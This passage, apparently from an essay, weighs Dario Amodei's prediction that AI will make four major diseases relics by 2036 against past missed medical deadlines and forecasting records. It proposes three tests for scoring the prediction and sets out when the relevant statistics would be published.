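The comparison with the moon landing was misleading because engineers in 1961 knew the physics they needed, while nobody in 1971 knew what made a cell cancerous. Congress had just given the National Cancer Institute about $50 million more, mostly to look for viruses that cause cancer in people, which seemed the most promising lead. Viruses turned out to cause only a minority of human cancers. But by studying animal cancer viruses, scientists found genes that also drive cancer in people, including the one behind chronic myeloid leukaemia. That discovery led to imatinib, a pill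 that prevents almost all deaths from this leukaemia. American regulators approved it 30 years after Nixon signed the law.

The long-term gains against cancer are large. The American Cancer Society (2026) estimates that the fall in the cancer death rate since 1991 has prevented 4.8 million American deaths. *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) attributes the fall mainly to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that seven in ten patients now survive at least five years after diagnosis, up from half in the mid-1970s. Part of that improvement comes from finding cancers sooner, which starts the five-year count earlier.

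### An end to cancer deaths by 2015

In February 2003, Andrew von Eschenbach, the director of the National Cancer Institute, announced a goal "to eliminate the suffering and death from cancer by 2015" (*NCI Director Sets A Goal*, The Cancer Letter, 2003). In *2015* (Miller, 2003), an interview for the institute's website, he said doctors would eliminate some cancers and control the rest, so that people could live with them as they do with diabetes. He did not mean curing cancer, and he did not expect anyone to eliminate it completely in the foreseeable future. His target was easier than Amodei's, and he allowed 12 years for it rather than 10.

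His reasoning was similar to the case for AI-driven cures. He thought knowledge of cancer was growing exponentially, like a penny that doubles every day and is worth over $5 million by day 30. As evidence, he said the number of cancer research papers had grown from about 130,000 in 1971 to almost 1.5 million. That number had doubled about every nine years. At that rate, it would double little more than once more before 2015, which would not necessarily double the number of cures.

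Von Eschenbach also cited AI, which researchers had used to find patterns of blood proteins that seemed to reveal early ovarian cancer. Statisticians later found that the patterns might have come from how laboratories had processed the samples, and the planned test never reached the market.

Von Eschenbach (2003) grew more confident as the year went on, writing in a budget document that October, "We will not fail!" In 2005, a senator asked what it would cost to reach the goal by 2010. According to *A Message from NCI Director Dr. Andrew C. von Eschenbach*, the answer was $4.2 billion over five years on top of the institute's usual budget of nearly $5 billion a year, though he admitted that even this might not be enough.

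He expected 570,280 Americans to die of cancer in 2005. About 596,000 died of it in 2015, though the age-standardised death rate fell by about a sixth between 2003 and 2015. Many cancers have since become chronic diseases, as he predicted, but progress has been far slower than he expected.

### Alzheimer's by 2025

In May 2012, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a plan whose first goal was to prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's by 2025. HHS conceded in its latest update, the *National Plan to Address Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), that the disease "is not yet entirely preventable or treatable". That wording overstates the progress, since the two approved drugs that target amyloid slow the decline by less than a third and nobody has a proven way to prevent the disease. Still, doctors had no drug that slowed it in 2012, and they now also have blood tests that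 can spare some patients a brain scan or a spinal tap.

Lack of money doesn't explain why the project fell short. The government's annual spending on dementia research rose from $448 million in 2011 to $3.9 billion in 2024, according to GAO's *National Alzheimer's Project*, a June 2026 report by Congress's auditors. The auditors also found that HHS had no measurable near-term goals for the project as a whole. HHS had published targets and dates for some activities for several years, but stopped in 2020 because the work was burdensome and few people seemed interested. That made it harder to see how far behind the project was.

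The date has since moved. In draft recommendations from July 2026, advisers to HHS (2026) wrote that the country could achieve accurate diagnosis, prevention and treatment within five years, or by about 2031, with the right research investments.

This history counts against Amodei's prediction because AI, like extra funding, would work mainly by increasing the amount of research. An almost ninefold increase in funding for Alzheimer's research didn't defeat the disease in 13 years. Amodei could reply that money mostly pays for more researchers of the same ability, whereas AI might produce better ideas. Much of the money also came late in the period, so some of the research it paid for has not yet produced results. More than 100 Alzheimer's drugs were in trials in June 2025.

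### Goals with more time

When President Joe Biden relaunched the Cancer Moonshot, a federal research programme, in February 2022, he aimed to halve the age-standardised cancer death rate in 25 years. That requires a fall of about 2.7% a year. At the recent pace of 1.5% a year, the rate would fall by 31% in that time. In 2024, Amodei thought a 95% cut was possible. Achieving that in ten years would require the rate to fall by about 26% a year.

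When Biden first led the Cancer Moonshot, as vice president in 2016, its goal was to make ten years of progress in five. That would only double the pace, while Amodei expects a tenfold increase. It is hard to check whether the Moonshot met its goal, because nobody had defined what ten years of progress would look like.

In September 2016, Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, the paediatrician Priscilla Chan, pledged $3 billion over ten years towards curing, preventing or managing all diseases by the end of the century. Including "managing" made the goal easier, since a disease that patients control with daily pills would count, but they still allowed more than eight times as long as Amodei did.

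The World Health Organization came close to meeting one very ambitious deadline. In 1967, it began a programme to eradicate smallpox within ten years, and the last natural case occurred in October 1977, less than a year late. But a smallpox vaccine had existed since 1796, so the job was to deliver it. Of the four illnesses Amodei named, heart disease is the most similar, because cheap drugs already prevent many heart attacks. But most patients need those drugs every day for life, whereas one vaccination usually protected someone from smallpox for years.

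### What other AI leaders predict

Amodei is not the only AI executive to make such predictions, but his wording is unusually firm.

| Who | When | What AI would do | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | November 2026 | Make "real significant strides" in curing diseases | November 2027 to May 2028 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | October 2026 | Find a candidate treatment for a major disease | About late 2028 |
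| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | 2025 | "Maybe" help cure all disease | About 2035 |
| Dario Amodei | November 2026 | Make four diseases "relics of the past" | Before November 2036 |
| Rene Haas, Arm's chief executive | September 2026 | Help cure cancer | "In our lifetime" |

Hassabis made the broadest claim but hedged it with "maybe" and "or so". Brockman gave the earliest date, but almost any good result would count as the significant stride he predicted. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) points out that, since ChatGPT came out, people have been promising huge breakthroughs within 12 to 18 months. It also reports that Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, claims many AI researchers are so sure of a cancer cure that they have taken up smoking. Sankar called this a delusion. If he is right about the smoking, optimistic forecasts are already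 putting people's health at risk.

Altman's hope is the easiest to reconcile with how long trials usually take. EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years* (2026) reports that he called finding a candidate an early step, with testing and regulatory review still to come. If AI found a candidate in October 2028 and it entered human trials immediately, the usual 8.3 years would take it to early 2037, just after Amodei's deadline.

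Haas allowed the most time, perhaps a generation. He told the BBC that working out how cancer affects a DNA marker is still "too complex" for people and computers, but that better computers will solve it (Ingham, 2026, *Arm chief says AI will help cure cancer 'in our lifetime'*). He was on the board of the drug company AstraZeneca until April 2026, so he may have known better than most technology executives how long drugs take to develop. But all five men run businesses that gain when people expect a lot from AI.

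### Amodei's record on AI

One of Amodei's earlier forecasts has broadly come true. In August 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years AI might seem like a well-educated person during an hour's conversation. By 2025 the best models could discuss almost any subject at that level, though they still made some mistakes that a well-educated person wouldn't.

Amodei's best-known miss is his March 2025 prediction that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months. Jessica Taylor, posting on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, judged this false for September 2025 in any sense that matters. Some readers argued that he might have meant lines of code, which would be easier to achieve, but one cited an analysis finding that the prediction wasn't true even at Anthropic. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so he was right about the trend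 but expected it too soon.

Amodei's forecast for powerful AI can't be judged yet. In 2025, Anthropic expected it in late 2026 or early 2027, but by June 2026 Amodei's wording suggested mid-2027 or later, a delay of at least several months. Anthropic described AI with intellectual abilities like those of Nobel Prize winners and the ability to work for hours, days or even weeks. A reader of Taylor's post pointed out that discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize take years. An AI could therefore meet Anthropic's description and still be unable to work out the cause of Alzheimer's on its own.

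Like Amodei, other forecasters have expected progress too soon. Taylor checked eleven predictions about AI in 2025, and eight were too optimistic. One was partly right, and one was correct. The correct one came from the AI critic Gary Marcus, who predicted that no system would pass more than four of a set of hard tests by the end of the year. The eleventh was Taylor's own, and she had expected too little. She warned that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to be optimists, so her sample may make forecasters in general look more optimistic than they are.

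Doubters have also been badly wrong about AI. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of difficult competition maths problems. They expected the best model to score about 13% by mid-2022, but it scored 50%. At least one of the optimists on Taylor's list was only slightly wrong. He thought that by the end of September 2025, a model about as good as OpenAI's o3 could fit into 256 gigabytes of graphics memory. Taylor judged this false but close, because the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model with similar scores within the next three months.

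### Why maths and software move faster

Altman bases his hope for medicine partly on AI's success in mathematics, but AI gets feedback much faster in mathematics than it can from patients. A computer can run a program's tests in seconds or minutes and check a formal proof line by line. AI companies also use automatic checks like these to train their models. The model tries a problem, software marks the answer, and training makes the model more likely to reuse methods that worked.

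An AI that needs a minute to check each attempt can make more than five million attempts in ten years, learning from each before the next. If each check is a seven-year test of a treatment, it can finish only one in that time, and running more trials at once doesn't shorten the wait.

Unlike a failed proof, a bad drug can also kill people. A correct proof settles the question for everyone, and people can copy it for free, but a treatment may work in only some patients, and somebody has to make and deliver every dose.

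Parts of biology can already be tested quickly, as software can. A laboratory can find out within days or weeks whether a designed protein sticks to its target, which helps explain why AI has improved quickly at designing such proteins. Haas seems to expect computers to predict what happens in a whole person too, but those predictions take much longer to check.

### Two records, two parts of the forecast

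Amodei's prediction combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about disease. Optimists' predictions about AI have often come true within a year or two of the date they gave, which supports the first forecast fairly well but is much weaker evidence for the second. Congress wanted to conquer cancer by 1976, and half a century later the disease still kills more than 600,000 Americans a year.

The medical track record has weaknesses too. Three missed deadlines are a small sample, which may be skewed because people remember famous failures. The deadlines were partly meant to inspire researchers and raise money, so officials may have chosen dates they did not expect to meet. None of those efforts had anything like powerful AI to help.

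The people behind the earlier promises also had reasons to think their time was different. The advisers in 1970 pointed to a decade of progress, and von Eschenbach pointed to "unprecedented growth" in knowledge, technology and resources. These advances were real. Amodei may have a better reason than they did, but he also set a harder target than von Eschenbach or the Alzheimer's plan did, applied it to four groups of diseases at once, and allowed less time to reach it.

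## How could one tell in 2036 whether he was right?

Amodei didn't say how rare a disease has to be before it counts as a "relic", so his prediction can't be scored as worded. A fair verdict needs rules set in advance. The three tests proposed below, which Amodei has not agreed to, range from the near-disappearance of each disease to the mere existence of a very good treatment.

### What he left open

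The deadline is the easy part. Counted from the video's release, "less than a decade" runs out on 10 November 2036.

Amodei did not say where these diseases would be relics of the past, and a disease can be nearly gone in Denmark but common in Chad. In his 2024 essay, he distinguished between developing a cure and ridding the world of a disease. He guessed that "maybe 50%" of AI's health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. If AI cut cancer by 95% in rich countries, half of that benefit would be a cut of about 48% in poor ones. So by his estimate, cancer could still be common in poor countries after it had become rare in rich ones.

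"Mental illness" has no clear boundary either. It is probably fairest to judge Amodei by the four examples he gave in 2024: post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), depression, schizophrenia and addiction.

The condition "if we do this right" is harder to handle, because counting it as part of the forecast could excuse any failure, but ignoring it would be unfair if, say, a war destroyed the world's chip factories. One solution is to list in advance the few events that would cancel the forecast, such as a multi-year ban on advanced AI. A slowdown of a year or two shouldn't be on the list, because Amodei was already calling for one when he gave the date.

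### What elimination and eradication mean

Public-health specialists have had to define words like these for their campaigns. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* gives definitions from a 1997 workshop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Fewer cases or deaths, down to a level acceptable in the area, with continuing effort | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of a disease | No new cases in a defined area, with continuing effort | Tetanus in newborn babies |
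| Eradication | No new infections anywhere, permanently, so the effort can stop | Smallpox |
| Extinction | The germ no longer exists, even in laboratories | None |

Dowdle notes that control and elimination can also apply to diseases that don't spread. Eradication applies only to infections. Smallpox passed from person to person, so once vaccinators had broken every chain of infection, countries could stop vaccinating. But arteries clog and cells mutate in each new generation, so people would have to keep preventing or curing heart disease and cancer forever.

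Officials also talk of eliminating a disease "as a public health problem", which means getting it below a chosen threshold. For leprosy, the threshold is one case per 10,000 people, according to the Carter Center, an American health charity. About 25 people in 10,000 develop cancer each year, so reaching the leprosy threshold would take a 96% fall, close to the 95% that Amodei thought possible in 2024.

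### Three tests for four diseases

All three tests compare 2036 with 2026:

- **Strict:** cases or deaths worldwide have fallen by 99%.
- **Middle:** the worldwide rate, adjusted for age, has fallen by 95%.
- **Weak:** a major regulator has approved a treatment that cures or prevents most cases, whether or not most patients can get it.

| Disease | Strict test | Middle test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|---|
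| Cancer | Under 200,000 new cases and 100,000 deaths a year | Rates of new cases and deaths both 95% lower | A cure for most patients whose cancer has spread |
| Heart disease | Under 90,000 deaths a year from blocked heart arteries | Rates of deaths and first heart attacks both 95% lower | A treatment that prevents most heart attacks that happen despite today's drugs |
| Alzheimer's | Under 400,000 people living with it | Rate of new cases 95% lower | A treatment that prevents most cases or cures most patients |
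| Mental illness | About 3 million people with depression and 200,000 with schizophrenia, with similar falls for PTSD and addiction | Share of people with each of the four conditions 95% lower | Lasting recovery for most patients with each condition |

The middle test uses age-adjusted rates so that an ageing population doesn't count against Amodei's prediction. For Alzheimer's, it counts only new cases because his goal in 2024 was prevention.

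The weak test needs the most careful wording, because a loose version has arguably come true already. About seven in ten American cancer patients survive for five years, and cheap pills can prevent many heart attacks. The test therefore covers only things that medicine could not do in 2026. For cancer, the patients who prove that a treatment works would have to start it by November 2031 to allow for the usual five-year wait.

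Amodei said all four diseases would be relics, so he is fully right only if all four are. If each had an even chance of becoming one and the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four doing so would be one in 16. The real chance would be higher, because powerful AI would help with all four at once, but it could not exceed one in two. It would still be worth scoring each disease separately, since ending even one would be a historic achievement.

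He also predicted only what would happen to the diseases, so the forecast would still come true if chemists found the cures without AI, though his argument for it would have been wrong.

### How fast the rates would have to fall

To fall by 95% in ten years, a rate must drop by about 26% a year, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05. A 99% fall requires a drop of about 37% a year, and a halving requires about 7%. The next table compares these annual declines with recent trends.

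| Measure | Recent fall per year | Time to halve at this pace | Time to fall by 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer death rate, world | 0.8% | 86 years | 370 years |
| Cancer death rate, US | 1.5% | 46 years | 200 years |
| Heart and circulatory death rate, world | 1.4% | 49 years | 210 years |
| Heart disease death rate, US | 1.6% | 43 years | 190 years |
| Rate of new dementia cases, Europe and North America | 1.4% | 49 years | 210 years |
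| Share of people with a mental disorder | No clear fall | – | – |

The middle test would require the American cancer death rate to fall about 20 times as fast as it does now, and the world's rate about 37 times as fast. Amodei's compressed 21st century is only a tenfold speed-up. So even if he is right about the pace of research, speeding up present trends to match wouldn't be enough for any of the diseases. The new treatments would have to work much better than the ones behind those trends.

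Reducing the number of patients is harder still. UICC's *IARC releases GLOBOCAN 2024* (2026) quotes Freddie Bray of IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, as saying that rates must fall by 2% a year just to keep the numbers of cases and deaths constant. Cutting the number of cancer deaths by 95% in ten years would therefore require the death rate to fall by about 27% a year.

Australia has cut new cases of one cancer, cervical cancer, at close to the pace needed for a halving. After national screening began in 1991, the rate fell from 14 per 100,000 women in 1994 to 7.7 in 2003, according to the broadcaster SBS. That is about 6% a year. Over the next 18 years it fell by only about 1% a year, to 6.3 in 2021, because screening had already prevented the cases that were easiest to prevent.

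### When the figures would come out

A referee could apply the weak test on the day of the deadline by looking up which treatments regulators have approved. The other two tests depend on statistics that are published years later.

| Disease | Main source | Delay in a recent edition | Figures for 2036 due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | GLOBOCAN, from IARC | 2024 figures in July 2026 | Mid-2038 |
| Heart disease | Global Burden of Disease study, University of Washington | 2023 figures in autumn 2025 | Autumn 2038 |
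| Alzheimer's | The same study, which counts all dementias together | 2023 figures in autumn 2025 | Autumn 2038 |
| Mental illness | World Health Organization (WHO) | 2021 figures in September 2025 | About 2040 |

The middle test must be adjusted because the dementia figures combine several diseases. Alzheimer's accounts for 60–70% of dementia, so if new cases of Alzheimer's fell by 95% and nothing else changed, new cases of dementia would fall by only 57–67%.

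Many of these numbers are estimates. UICC reports that only one in three countries has high-quality data on new cancers, and only one in four has reliable data on cancer deaths. Elsewhere, statisticians rely partly on older figures or on data from neighbouring countries. Such estimates could miss a sudden fall in cases or deaths, so it might take years to show up in the world totals.

Countries with complete records would give an earlier answer, but some of them are also slow to publish data. The University of Sydney's *Australia on track to eliminating cervical cancer* (2025) describes an annual report on cervical cancer whose latest data in November 2025 were from 2021.

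Even so, referees in November 2036 would have a good idea of the result, because they should already have the world cancer figures for 2034. If rates had been falling by the same percentage each year towards the 95% target, the 2034 rates would be about 91% lower than those in 2026.

### Why a cure does not end a disease

Hepatitis C shows that a disease can still kill many people years after scientists find a cure. A 12-week treatment that cures 95% of patients has existed since 2015, according to WHO's *Global Hepatitis Report 2026* (2026), so hepatitis C easily passes the weak test. But 47 million people still had the virus in 2024, and about 240,000 died of it that year. From 2015 to 2024, new infections fell by 8% and deaths by 12%. Deaths fell by about 1.4% a year, no faster than the world's death rate from heart disease is falling now.

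WHO found that only a fifth of the people who needed hepatitis C treatment had received it, and that 11 million people with a diagnosis were still not on it. The first of the new drugs cost $84,000 a course in the United States. Prices have since dropped a great deal, but many people don't know they're infected, because the infection often causes no symptoms for years. People can also catch it again after being cured. About 44% of new infections are in people who inject drugs, and health programmes give them an average of 35 clean needles and syringes each a year, against a target of 300.

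Egypt did far better. The government tested about 50 million people in 2018 and 2019 and treated millions with cheap, locally made drugs. WHO reported in 2023 that the share of Egyptians with the virus had fallen from 10% to 0.38% in just over a decade. That 96% fall is close to the pace the middle test requires. It's the best precedent for Amodei's timescale, although it covers one disease in one country, and Egypt had a cure for most of that time.

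Cervical cancer shows how long prevention takes. In 2008, England began vaccinating girls aged 12 and 13 against HPV, the virus that causes almost all cases. The World Economic Forum (2024) cites figures from May 2024 showing that vaccination had cut cases by 90%. But the oldest of those girls were still in their twenties. Abnormal cells usually take 15 to 20 years to become cancer, according to WHO's *Cervical cancer* (2026), and most women who get the disease are older. About 604,000 women developed it in 2024, nearly two decades after the first vaccine went on sale.

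Australia started vaccinating girls against HPV in 2007. The Australian Government's *Australia on track to eliminate cervical cancer by 2035* reports that no woman under 25 was diagnosed with cervical cancer in 2021, for the first time since records began in 1982. If Australia eliminates the disease by 2035, it will have taken 28 years from the start of vaccination. "Elimination" here means fewer than four new cases per 100,000 women a year, so more than 500 women could still develop the cancer each year.

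The rest of the world is well behind. BusinessDay reports that a WHO specialist put global HPV vaccine coverage at 31% in November 2025. WHO wants every country to vaccinate 90% of girls, screen 70% of women and treat 90% of those with cervical disease by 2030. UICC's *Global strategy for the elimination of cervical cancer* lists a 42% fall in cervical cancer rates among the expected benefits. WHO's modelling projects that fall for 2045 and a 97% fall for 2120. So even if every country meets the targets, one of the most preventable cancers will take about a century to pass the middle test.

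Some people also turn down treatments that work. Amodei worried about this in 2024 but expected most of them to accept such treatments eventually. The University of Sydney warns that falling vaccination and screening rates in Australia could undermine future gains.

Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated, and it took 181 years from the first vaccine to the last natural case. It had all three features that Dowdle considers most important for eradication. A vaccine stopped its spread, health workers could identify cases, and the virus had no animal host. Smallpox also caused an obvious rash, whereas Alzheimer's and heart disease develop unnoticed for decades.

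### Bets on an Alzheimer's cure

People have been betting on Alzheimer's cures for years, often with play money on the website Manifold. Most of the odds below date from 2025, before Amodei made his forecast.

Manifold's *When will Alzheimers be cured* is the question closest to the weak test. To qualify, a cure must work at every stage of the disease, but it doesn't have to be widely available. The expected date was 2041, about five years after Amodei's deadline.

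Other questions set a lower bar. In December 2025, traders in Manifold's *By 2035, will the FDA approve a drug that slows the yearly* gave a 57% chance to an approved drug that slows Alzheimer's by at least half. In July 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will we have a treatment for Alzheimer's disease that halts the progression* gave a 53% chance to one that slows it by 90%, also by 2035. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a 90% slowing is far harder to achieve than a 50% one. Only eight people had bet on one question and five on the other, so neither figure is very reliable.

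The rules of these bets are more useful than the odds. Manifold's *Will Alzheimer’s be cured by 2040?*, which stood at 57% in June 2025, requires the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to have approved a treatment that halts the decline in at least 75% of cases. Traders still had to ask whether every form of the disease counted and whether a cure had to be a drug. When one asked what would happen if the FDA no longer existed, the question's creator decided that any treatment people could legally use would then count as approved.

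The most careful bet came from David Schneider-Joseph, in *In Defense Of The Amyloid Hypothesis*, an essay on the theory that amyloid causes Alzheimer's. He predicted that within 12 years, a treatment that works only by reducing amyloid would slow decline by at least 75% in a placebo-controlled trial, a result that chance alone would have to produce less than once in 1,000 trials. He said he would be proved wrong early if a safe treatment cleared amyloid extremely well before symptoms started but came nowhere near 75%. In December 2025, traders in Manifold's *Will David Schneider-Joseph's bet about Beta Amyloids and Alzheimer's end up true* gave him a 46% chance of being right. Amodei could make his forecast much more useful by also naming a result that would prove it wrong early.

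Forecasters on another site, Metaculus, have considered a more experimental idea, resetting old cells to a younger state. In *Will a partial reprogramming-based therapy receive regulatory approval for treating Alzheimer’s disease*, they give it a 15% chance of approval before 2035. An earlier forecast was 48%, so such forecasts can change a lot. Expert panels are an alternative to betting, and *Prospects for Future Advances in Alzheimers Disease* (2024) reports that their predictions about Alzheimer's and heart disease have been moderately accurate.

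### Signs to watch in 2028, 2030 and 2033

Rates probably won't fall steadily, because cures would take years to arrive and might then work quickly. But if the fall starts later, it will have to be steeper for the prediction to come true by 2036.

| Year the fall begins | Yearly fall needed for 95% by 2036 | Yearly fall needed for a halving by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 26% | 7% |
| 2028 | 31% | 8% |
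| 2030 | 39% | 11% |
| 2033 | 63% | 21% |

By the end of **2028**, Eli Lilly should have reported the results of its donanemab prevention trial. A large benefit would make preventing Alzheimer's by 2036 much more plausible. Results may also be out by then from Phase 3 trials of trontinemab, an antibody that crosses more easily from the blood into the brain. Schneider-Joseph calculated in a comment on Manifold that trontinemab seemed to slow decline by 71% on average in a small early trial. But the figure was 9% at one dose and 123% at the other, so the larger trials could succeed or fail.

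On the usual timetable, a new drug would have to enter human trials by about late 2028 to win approval by late 2036. It would be useful to count how many possible cures for the four diseases have entered trials by late 2028. It should also be clear by then whether powerful AI has arrived, as Amodei expected in June 2026.

In **2030**, the best evidence will be how drugs designed by the AI models of 2026 are doing in Phase 2 trials. If half of them pass, compared with 28% of drugs in general, AI is probably choosing better drug targets, which would support a central part of Amodei's argument. Progress toward WHO's 2030 goals will show how well countries deliver the cures and vaccines they already have. For hepatitis C, the goal is 80% fewer new infections than in 2015.

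By **2033**, any treatment that will pass the weak test should be in its final trials or already on sale. An Alzheimer's treatment that moved as fast as donanemab would have to start its main trial by late 2032. Doctors will know how many of the cancer patients who began a new treatment in 2028 relapsed within five years.

In 2033, death rates will be available up to about 2031. If they had been falling by the same percentage each year towards the 95% target, they would be 78% lower than in 2026. If they are still falling by only 1% or 2% a year, almost the whole drop would have to come in the last few years before the deadline.
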